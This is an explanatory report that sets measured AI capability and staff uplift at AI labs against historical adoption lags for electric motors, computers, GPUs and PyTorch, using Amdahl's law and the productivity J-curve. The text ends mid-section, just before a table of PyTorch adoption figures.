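# Adoption lags and workflow integration costs in realizing AI research speedups

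## What is the difference between an AI system's measured ability and a real speedup of research?

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research. An agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, can write the code for an experiment, launch it, read the error messages and try again. At Anthropic, one of the frontier labs that train the most capable models, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the codebase in May 2026, according to its 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*.

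How much an AI system speeds up research is a separate question from its measured ability, and harder to measure. Staff have to learn the tools, decide what an agent is allowed to work on, and check what it produces. The parts of research that involve no programming continue at the old pace. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, as offices did with computers, and AI labs may be going through a similar but much shorter delay.

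### The terms

People use "productivity" for several different quantities, so it helps to follow one example through all of them. The example is an agent that writes and repairs training code, the software that turns data and computing power into a new model.

*Measured capability* is what a model achieves on benchmarks (standard tests) or timed tasks under test conditions. Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The 52x figure describes how much faster the finished program runs, not how much faster researchers work. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading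 it as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code left.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, regardless of how long the model takes. Anthropic cites a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is the latest firm estimate. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because the model had reached the upper limit of what METR's existing tasks can measure.

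*Task speedup* is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI than without it. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days of work. With eight-hour days, that is a task speedup of 8x to 12x, but it comes from a single case that Anthropic chose to illustrate a point.

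*Uplift* is the gain in a person's or team's output from having AI, compared with working without it. An engineer who fixes crashes ten times faster with AI also attends meetings, decides which runs to launch, waits for them and debates the results, so their weekly output rises by much less than tenfold. *Research acceleration* is the increase in the pace of a whole research programme, from idea to better model, that is due to AI. It is broader than one engineer's uplift because the programme also depends on other people, computing power and good ideas.

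Suppose a lab gets a model that can repair training code in March, but its engineers don't trust it with live incidents until September. Those six months are part of the *adoption lag*, the time between a capability becoming available and an organisation getting its full benefit. *Integration cost* is the labour and computing power the lab uses, and the output it loses, while fitting the model into existing work. Staff have to document how the cluster behaves, set permissions, build automatic checks and clean up after early mistakes.

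### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for how far a partial speedup can go. Take a piece of work that needs one unit of time without AI. Let p be the share of that time spent on steps that AI speeds up, and let s be the speedup on those steps. The other steps still take 1 − p, and the accelerated ones now take p/s. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and the overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

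S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding and repairs fill half of the engineer's week (p = 0.5) and the agent makes them ten times faster (s = 10), the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the overall speedup S is about 1.8. Even an infinitely fast agent would only raise S to 2. Using the agent for more of the work has a larger effect. With p = 0.75 and s still at 10, S is about 3.1. A better model can raise both p and s. Adoption mostly raises p, because even a very capable agent can't speed up cluster repairs without access to the cluster.

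The formula leaves out integration cost, but adding it is easy. If checking the agent's work takes up another tenth of the week, the total becomes 0.65 and S drops to about 1.5. One can also apply the formula a second time, to the programme. If engineering of this kind accounts for 40% of the time between an idea and a finished model, engineers who work 1.8 times faster speed up the whole by about 1.2. (All these shares are illustrative.)

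Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that their mix stays fixed. An engineer who plans the next experiment while the agent works will get a larger speedup than the law predicts. So may a team that changes its method and runs fifty experiments that each take little effort, where it used to deliberate over one.

### From lines of code to progress

Anthropic has published more numbers about its own speedup than most companies, and they differ widely because they measure different things.

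The largest figure comes from Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This counts output at one stage of the work. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. But the company adds that it does not reward people for lines written, so nobody has an obvious reason to pad the count.

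The second number, 4x, comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. Anthropic describes the method in section 2.3.5 of the system card, or safety and testing report, for Claude Opus 4.7. It expects that the true figure was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases or the wording, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate what AI does for them.

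How much lower is in dispute. Strictly, a 4x productivity gain would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having its staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI, including thinking and meetings. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treats this as very unlikely. Its author guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

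Part of the difference may come from confusing speed with value, which METR tried to measure separately in a survey published in May 2026. It asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become. The median gain in speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x.

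Measured ability and real research speedup differ because people with AI take on different work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of the working week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Nine-tenths of the week runs at normal speed and one-tenth at 30x, so the week appears to go 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast, but the website may add almost nothing to the research. A speed measure can also understate the gain when AI makes possible valuable work that nobody could have attempted before. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, including low-value ones they took on because AI made them quick. Anthropic refers to projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude the website if respondents took the wording literally.

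METR acknowledges that its survey used a convenience sample, that only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and that respondents may misjudge what their work would be like without AI. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR adds that even a perfect measure of value per person would only be a proxy for research acceleration, because it would miss changes in how the organisation works and anything agents contribute on their own.

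For the programme as a whole, the relevant measure is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. By Anthropic's own assessment, then, AI had less than doubled the pace of progress, even with eight times the code and perhaps four times the output per person.

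METR has since cast doubt on that judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

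If "most" means somewhat more than half of the extra 0.9, AI by itself raises the pace to about 1.5x rather than 1.9x. The 1.9 is also a growth rate of measured capability, which METR uses as a stand-in for research progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks" and that METR's team disagreed on some points. Outsiders can check little of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that drawback in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

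Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the doubling threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares that filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination in the filing is a forecast, and there is still no public evidence demonstrating that AI has caused a doubling.

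A key question is how much productivity uplift is needed to accelerate research by a given amount. When it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or near 40x. Redwood Research's post puts the requirement at about 5x, under its strict definition. The autumn figures fit the lower number better. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, at a time when progress had sped up 1.9x. If those staff overestimated, the uplift needed is lower still. The comparison is loose because the 12x is relative to having no AI, while the 1.9x is relative to a period when staff already had some.

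### Four explanations for a shortfall

A lab's research may speed up less than its models' test results suggest for four reasons. The first is slow adoption. Agents could already write more of the training code, but engineers have not learned what to delegate, or nobody has given the agents the permissions they need. The second is a bottleneck, a step that has not sped up and so limits the rest. Repaired jobs still queue for chips, for example, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Third, the models may lack an ability that the work requires, such as judging which training runs are worth doing, though how much of the gap this explains is contested. Fourth, the measurements may be wrong, so the shortfall could be smaller or larger than it seems. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, counting lines of code treats longer code as more output, and people misjudge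 their own speed.

The explanations call for different responses. Patience and training cure a delay, and do nothing about a missing ability.

Researchers can separate adoption delay from other limits on a speedup by keeping the model fixed and checking whether its benefit grows over time. Suppose an agent speeds up individual tasks tenfold, and a lab uses it unchanged for a year, measuring engineers' uplift each quarter. The lab finds 1.2x at the start, then 1.5x, 1.65x and about 1.73x. The remaining distance to 1.8x halves every quarter, so the gap between 1.2x and 1.8x was due to adoption delay. The gap between 1.8x and tenfold has some other cause, because time alone will not close it. If uplift had stayed flat from the first month, adoption delay would have been negligible.

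The test does not classify every obstacle cleanly. In practice, it sorts obstacles by whether the organisation can remove them on its own, so a review queue that managers can fix by reorganising in one quarter will look like a delay, while a shortage of chips will not. The lab may improve the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, because that is part of adoption. It should hold computing power and headcount steady, or correct for changes in them, and measure output with something better than asking people how they feel.

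Anthropic predicts a large delay in the wider economy. It would expect major changes in the world even if capabilities stayed frozen, because today's models have barely begun to spread. It makes no such claim about its own research, and its data could not show whether a similar delay exists there, because the models kept changing. Code per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work unsupervised for longer. Respondents to METR's survey estimated a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Their figures also combine the effects of better models and better habits.

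A real freeze in model development is rare at a frontier lab. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 alone. A lab could instead keep a randomly chosen group of engineers on an older model for two or three quarters while everyone else moved to newer ones, though this would slow that group down.

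## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise productivity?

Labs replace their AI models too often for anyone to watch one model's benefits build up over several years. Economists have much longer records for electric motors and computers. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that people use them across the whole economy and they need complementary inventions, such as new factory layouts or office routines, before they raise productivity. Firms bought both long before the productivity statistics improved.

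### Motors in steam-age factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes a typical factory of the early 1880s, in which one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. The engine or wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and smaller shafts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shafts. The shafts and belts ran from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room, and if the engine broke, work could stop in the whole factory.

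Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, and for years they changed only the power source. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the owners installed motors in the basement, near the engines they replaced, and belted them to the existing shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms. The belts, pulleys and countershafts upstairs stayed in place, so the friction remained.

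Using an electric motor to drive the existing shafts was sensible at the time, because manufacturers knew the shafts' faults and the change required little other work. But it brought little benefit. Large steam engines used fuel fairly efficiently, so steam often remained cheaper in the early 1890s for plants that needed a lot of power.

Engineers then began to divide the system. Under "group drive", each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines, so an idle cluster could stop. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that unit drive's effects on factory design and workflow mattered much more than the fuel it saved. Walls no longer had to support heavy overhead gear, so companies could build lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could place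 machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, so materials moved through the plant faster and with less backtracking. They could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made this case famous (a dynamo is an electric generator). David reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both measures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. The motors' share was about 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first installed one.

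The productivity gains from electricity came late and then quickly. David and Wright found that total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in US manufacturing for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few chance inventions. Output per unit of capital also rose most in the industries that had electrified most.

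Owners waited so long to rebuild mostly because their old factories still worked. A mill with sound walls, good shafts and a running engine made money, and demolishing it to improve materials handling did not pay. Power was also expensive until regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms between about 1914 and 1917. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave companies a reason to build new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start.

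Wages rose at the same time. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and fewer workers quit or lost their jobs. David and Wright think these labour-market changes and electrification strengthened each other and together produced the surge of the 1920s. The lag of forty-odd years therefore depended on the working life of buildings, the price of electricity and a long period of cheap labour, as well as on how long people needed to learn to use motors.

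### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet U.S. total factor productivity (TFP) growth fell from about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04% between 1966 and 1989. The economist Paul David pointed out in 1990 that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

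David returned to the subject in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), where he sorted economists' explanations into three groups. Some thought official statistics were missing the gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, or that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. David belonged to the third group, which expected the gains to come, but only after firms had reorganised themselves, at great cost and over decades.

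His figures on the spread of computers fit either of the last two explanations. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992. So when Solow wrote, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had in 1900.

Like the mill owners, offices first fitted the new technology into the systems they had. Many firms that bought personal computers in the 1980s used them as terminals for their existing mainframes, which needed only a small fraction of the computers' capabilities. Departments began with whatever was easiest to arrange. They gained new databases, reports to fill in and a need for technical support, but hardly changed how work was organised. David does not call this a mistake, since nobody had the data to judge whether another path would have been better.

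Some economists rejected the analogy between computers and dynamos because computers improved so much faster. Jack Triplett, for example, argued that the price of computing power had fallen far more quickly than the price of electricity. David replied that the two technologies had spread at nearly the same rate. From 1899 to 1914, the share of factory power that came from secondary motors, which drove tools and machines on the shop floor, grew by 26.2% a year. From 1979 to 1997, the computer share of equipment services grew by 26.4% a year. The close match is weak evidence because David chose both periods and the second figure is extrapolated from 1992 data. He conceded more on prices. Electricity became only 1.3% cheaper per year between 1892 and 1902, while computer services became 7.9% cheaper per year from 1987 to 1993, although the fall in electricity prices later accelerated.

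His better argument is that how fast a general-purpose technology raises productivity depends on how hard it is to change everything around it. A falling price does little to make those changes easier, so the argument holds even if the rates don't match.

*Computing Productivity* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, compared changes in computer use with changes in output at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as an ordinary investment of the same size would. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times larger. Random errors in firms' recorded computer stocks could explain part of this difference, because they obscure small one-year changes more than the larger changes that build up over several years. But Brynjolfsson and Hitt argue that the contribution grew because firms were also investing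 in new procedures and skills, which took years and did not show up as computer spending.

### Lags between countries and inside one company

Electricity was not exceptionally slow. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster. But the paper measures the time until a country takes up a technology, whereas a lab's adoption lag lasts until it gets the full benefit. A country could have a short lag by the paper's measure and still take decades to rebuild its factories.

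A single company is a closer match for a lab. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, 2021) examines AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and was the country's largest firm for much of the twentieth century. At one time more than half of its workers were operators, who connected calls by hand at switchboards. Inventors had built a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin installing mechanical switches until the late 1910s, and manual switching ended almost a century after the invention.

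AT&T had the money, the engineers and a working automatic switch, but almost every other part of the company was organized around the manual switchboard, which delayed automation. For instance, customers who had always asked an operator for a connection now needed telephones with dials and numbers to dial, and the company needed another way to record the calls it billed. AT&T could start automating only after it had adapted the equipment and the rest of the firm to each other. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in large markets, so it reached smaller ones as the equipment got cheaper and the markets grew.

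### The productivity J-curve

New layouts, trained staff and rewritten procedures are intangible capital. Companies spend a lot on them, but most of that spending never appears as investment in their accounts or in national statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how this omission affects measured productivity.

Start with the standard calculation. Let Y be recorded output, K capital and L labour, and write g for a growth rate. Let s_K and s_L be the payments to capital and labour as shares of recorded output. Measured productivity growth is the part of output growth that more capital and labour cannot explain:

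g_A = g_Y − s_K·g_K − s_L·g_L

Now suppose that the firm also produces intangible capital. Call the new amount it makes each year I, the price of a unit φ, and the accumulated stock U. True output is then Y + φI, and the firm makes it with three inputs instead of two:

Y + φI = A* · F(K, U, L)

A* is true productivity. Let η be the unrecorded share of true output, φI / (Y + φI), and let s_U be the income that the intangible stock earns, again as a share of recorded output. The difference between measured and true productivity growth is

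g_A − g_A* = −η·(s_K·g_K + s_L·g_L) + (1 − η)·s_U·g_U + g_(1−η)

The term with the minus sign covers additional workers and machines used to make intangible capital. Statisticians count these inputs but not the capital they produce, so they understate productivity. The middle term covers recorded output produced with the existing intangible capital. Statisticians count this output but not the intangible capital used to make it, so they overstate productivity. The last term is the growth of the recorded share of output, which is negative while a firm shifts effort towards unrecorded work and positive when it shifts back.

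Early on, a firm is building intangible capital and has hardly any to use, so the error in measured productivity is negative. Later, the firm has a large stock and is building more slowly, so the error turns positive. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. This order is not mathematically necessary, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that it is likely because a new asset has to exist before anyone can use it.

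### A lab that builds harnesses

Consider a lab with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips, which produces 100 units of research per quarter. Its researchers get access to an agent and decide to spend one day a week for two quarters building harnesses for it. The lab reports only research. Suppose that the harnesses from the first quarter add 10 units to each later quarter's research, and that those from the second quarter add another 10. (All these numbers are invented.)

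| Quarter | Recorded research | Unrecorded harness work | Research owed to existing harnesses | Recorded productivity against the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | −20% |
| 2 | 90 | 20 | 10 | −10% |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 20 | +20% |

Staff and chips do not grow, so the term with the minus sign in the equation is zero. There is no stock of harnesses in the first quarter, so only the last term remains. The recorded share of output falls from 100% to 80%, which makes the error −20%. The researchers are as productive as before, but a fifth of their output is not recorded.

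In the third quarter recorded output rises by a third, from 90 to 120. Of those 120 units, 100 are what the staff produced each quarter before building the harnesses, and 20 come from the harnesses, which they spent earlier working days building. A manager who looked only at the third quarter might wrongly conclude that the agent had made everyone a third more efficient. The lab is better off for owning the harnesses, but it gave up 30 units of research to build them. It breaks even halfway through the fourth quarter if the harnesses last. If a new model makes them useless after the third, as may happen when models change every few months, the lab ends 10 units behind.

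Whether the lab sees a dip depends on what it counts. In the table, it counts research results. A lab that counted lines of merged code, one of Anthropic's measures, would include the harness code as output and might see a rise in the first quarter.

The error can also fade while harness work continues. If researchers kept spending one day a week on harnesses, and old ones wore out as fast as new ones arrived, neither the investment nor the stock of harnesses would grow, and the error in productivity growth would be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something close to this for corporate research and development. US companies have invested in it at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel.

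### How much the American accounts miss

Nobody can observe intangible capital directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from company valuations. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the excess may be the value of unrecorded assets. Among listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, and each dollar of accumulated research and development with about $1.50 to $2.80, depending on the controls.

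They had no comparable company data for computers, so they assumed that each dollar of hardware or software was associated with $10 of market value. An earlier study had estimated $12, with a standard error of $4. On their assumption, true US productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the gap came from software, where investment was still growing fast.

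The 15.9% is therefore only as reliable as the assumed $10. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, which give smaller gaps, though the gaps for software were still growing. Their method also assumes that share prices are accurate and competition is perfect. It would count excess value as intangible capital even if some of that value came from market power or from investors being too optimistic about technology companies.

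Even a large stock of hidden assets does not explain why productivity growth slowed again after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. Corrected for hidden assets, it fell from 2.20% to 0.71%, a drop of 1.49 points. Companies were also building these assets before the slowdown, so the correction raises growth in both periods. The J-curve can therefore explain weak productivity statistics only while unrecorded investment is speeding up.

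### Real losses and accounting losses

In the harness example, the lab's total work never fell. Its measured output dipped only because the records undervalued the harnesses. Adoption can also cause real losses. Suppose that in the first quarter, 8 of the 20 units of harness work went into tools that never worked and into repairing damage done by a badly supervised agent. The lab would have produced 80 units of research and 12 of useful harnesses, 92 in all, and the other 8 would be lost even if the records valued every harness correctly.

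In practice, it can be hard to tell which costs are investments. A week spent finding out that an approach fails might teach a team something it uses later, which would make part of that week an investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of what they call intangible capital may be the cost of adjusting to new equipment, but they point out that a rival who wanted the same working system would have to pay that cost too. Their method cannot put a value on a failed project that leaves nothing behind, since investors would not pay for it.

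If a lab's productivity dip is only an accounting effect, its research will speed up later even if the lab changes nothing, because the assets already exist. Outside observers can't count on that speedup if the dip is a real loss.

For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to collect data on AI use in American manufacturing for 2017 and 2021. The survey was mandatory, unlike METR's survey of technical workers. In their companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), 22.8% of about 28,500 establishments reported any use of AI as of 2021. Few of those used it intensively.

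Plants that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. In a December 2025 version of their paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)".

The drop in profit doesn't show whether production was really disrupted or the dip was an effect of accounting. Companies usually book training and reorganisation as ordinary expenses, so profit falls in the year they build intangible capital, even if the investment is excellent. The buildup of unfinished goods is better evidence of a real disruption, because goods wait between two steps of production when one step no longer keeps pace with the other, and no change in accounting would remove that delay. The robots also suggest a real disruption, since they are ordinary recorded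 capital. A plant that buys robots and does not yet get more output from them will look unproductive even in perfect accounts, at least until it has learned to run them.

The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among older plants, about a third of the loss came from dropping structured management practices, the routines for tracking and improving production. These routines are a form of intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe firms building such capital as they adopt a technology, but some firms here destroyed capital they already had. McElheran told MIT Sloan that adopting AI requires systemic change and "that process introduces friction, particularly for established firms".

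McElheran and colleagues report in a July 2025 version of their paper that early adopters grew faster over time, on average, if they survived the initial dip. That average leaves out the plants that didn't survive, so a company deciding whether to adopt should expect less growth than the survivors had. The study supports the view that adopting AI can reduce output at first. But it covers industrial AI up to 2021, before companies had coding agents, so it doesn't show how much output a software lab might lose or for how long.

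### Which causes apply to an AI lab

The durability of existing factories delayed electrification more than anything else. A factory owner who wanted unit drive often needed a new building, and was reluctant to replace a sound mill that would earn money for another twenty years. A lab's software work doesn't have this obstacle, because a team that wants a different harness can write one and delete the old one.

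Labs also do not have to wait for suppliers, as manufacturers waited for utilities to provide cheap power. A frontier lab trains the model itself, and its staff can use it before customers do. A lab can copy a working harness to every team on the same day, whereas AT&T had to equip one exchange after another and could not justify the cost in small towns. However, the agents then need computing power that the lab could use for experiments. Cheap labour is not an obstacle either, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive, which gives labs a strong reason to save their time.

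AT&T also faced less competition than frontier labs do. For most of the period that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, it had few rivals who could take its customers by automating sooner, while frontier labs watch one another closely.

Other causes of the delay apply to AI almost unchanged. A lab that gives engineers a coding agent but changes nothing else has done what the Taftville mill did when it put motors in the basement. The code arrives faster but then waits for the same reviewers, as at Anthropic, in a process designed when writing code was the slow part. To get the larger gain, a lab may have to rearrange the work as factories did, for example by replacing some reviews with automatic checks. Nobody knows the best arrangement in advance, so labs will build some workflows that they later abandon. David warned that firms in such a transition would spend resources on "blind alleys".

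Labs also have AT&T's problem, because research code, data, computing schedules, security rules and the judgement of senior staff depend on one another, much as billing and customers' telephones depended on the switchboard. An agent that could run experiments alone is of limited use if the scheduler accepts jobs only from people, or if someone knows why last month's run failed but hasn't written it down.

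Companies could put computers on existing desks and replaced them every few years, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers took five to seven years to make their full contribution to productivity. Companies needed that time to change how people worked. So even when a technology doesn't require new factory buildings, that alone does not shorten the delay to months.

Two features of AI labs might shorten the lag further. First, the people who use the agents can usually change the tools themselves. In the large companies Brynjolfsson and Hitt sampled, most employees did not build software, so each new procedure had to pass through specialists, training and several layers of management. Second, labs find out sooner whether a change helped. A coding task or small experiment gives a result within hours or days, while a company that reorganises its sales department may need a year of sales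 to judge. Big training runs are an exception, because a lab may complete only a few a year and so learns about new ways of working on them nearly as slowly as an ordinary company does.

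## How quickly did machine learning researchers adopt GPUs and PyTorch?

Two changes in tools make it possible to check whether machine learning researchers adopt new technology faster than factories and offices did. After 2012, researchers began training neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images that carry out many simple calculations at once. After 2017, they moved to PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks. For both changes, there are counts of how many researchers had switched and when.

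### GPUs in the ImageNet contest

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its GPUs for calculations other than graphics. Researchers began to report results from neural networks trained on GPUs around 2009. *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a set of NVIDIA slides by Milakov, reports that in a 2011 traffic-sign benchmark, one such network from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA misread 0.56% of the signs, while humans misread 1.16%.

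The ImageNet challenge, a bigger contest, had far more influence. Teams received 1.2 million labelled photographs and wrote programs to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had error rates of 28% and 26%. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto reached 16.4%, while the runner-up managed 26.2%, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, took only five to six days to train on two graphics cards (NVIDIA, 2015).

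Milakov, of NVIDIA, puts the share of ImageNet teams using GPUs at 15% in 2012, 83% in 2013 and 95% in 2014. NVIDIA had an interest in reporting high numbers, and in 2013 and 2014 it provided hardware to teams that needed it. But the organisers independently report that the "vast majority" of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, the type of network that won in 2012.

Most of the jump from 15% to 83% came from new teams. The organisers list six teams for 2012, so the 15% is probably the Toronto team alone. In 2013 there were 24 teams, and 83% of them is 20 teams using GPUs. Even if all six teams from 2012 had returned with GPUs, at least 14 of the 20 had not competed the year before, so they had no 2012 entry to rewrite.

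An established team at the University of Amsterdam had used a GPU in 2011 to train a different kind of classifier. In 2013 it won the contest's object detection task by keeping its own method of describing colours in an image and adding a neural network to re-score the results. The mill owners who belted motors to their old shafts had also added new technology to an existing system, but Amsterdam gained more from doing so.

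Most ImageNet teams were using GPUs about six years after CUDA came out and one year after AlexNet. The six years include time when there was little to adopt, because a large network needs many labelled examples and fast GPU code for convolutions, the calculations at the heart of these networks. The ImageNet contest only started in 2010, and the Toronto team wrote its own convolution code for AlexNet. The one-year lag reflects how quickly people copied the method once all the parts existed and AlexNet's win had proved that they worked together.

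Krizhevsky made copying easier by sharing his source code, as Packt's *The relationship between Caffe and Caffe2* recounts. In September 2014, NVIDIA released cuDNN, a library of ready-made GPU routines for neural networks. Researchers at Berkeley built it into Caffe, a popular framework for building networks, and NVIDIA (2014) claimed that this made training up to ten times faster than on ordinary processors. By 2015 cuDNN also worked with the frameworks Theano and Torch, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Ramps Up GPU Deep Learning Performance*, so their users could get the speedup without writing GPU code. cuDNN came out a year after most ImageNet teams had switched to GPUs, so it can't explain why they switched.

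GPU hardware was also cheap compared with the ordinary servers needed for the same work. In 2013, R&D World reported that a Stanford team had used three GPU servers to build a neural network as large as one Google had built with about 1,000 ordinary servers. Slides hosted by CUG, a supercomputer users' group, put the cost at $33,000 for Stanford and $5 million for Google.

The ImageNet contest favoured fast adoption because entrants wanted to win and a public ranking showed them every year which method was best. Researchers working on problems without such a ranking had less reason to hurry, and the ImageNet counts don't include them.

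### PyTorch at the conferences

With a framework, researchers don't have to write the calculations behind a neural network by hand. Theano and Caffe were early frameworks, and Google released TensorFlow in 2015. In all three, users described the entire computation before the framework ran it. This could make programs faster, but it made mistakes harder to find.

Facebook researchers developed PyTorch with outside collaborators and released it in January 2017. It runs each line of code as soon as it reaches it, as ordinary Python does, so a researcher can pause a program halfway through and inspect the numbers. An earlier framework, Chainer, also worked this way but ran more slowly. In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) compared PyTorch with up to five other frameworks on each of six benchmarks and found it was always within 17% of the fastest. They were willing to give up about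 10% of speed for a framework that was much simpler to use.

The best-known count of users is Horace He's *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019* (The Gradient, 2019), which searched papers from major conferences for the names PyTorch and TensorFlow. It excluded papers that mentioned both, and papers with authors at Google, which made TensorFlow, or Facebook, which made PyTorch. The shares below are PyTorch papers divided by all papers that used either framework.

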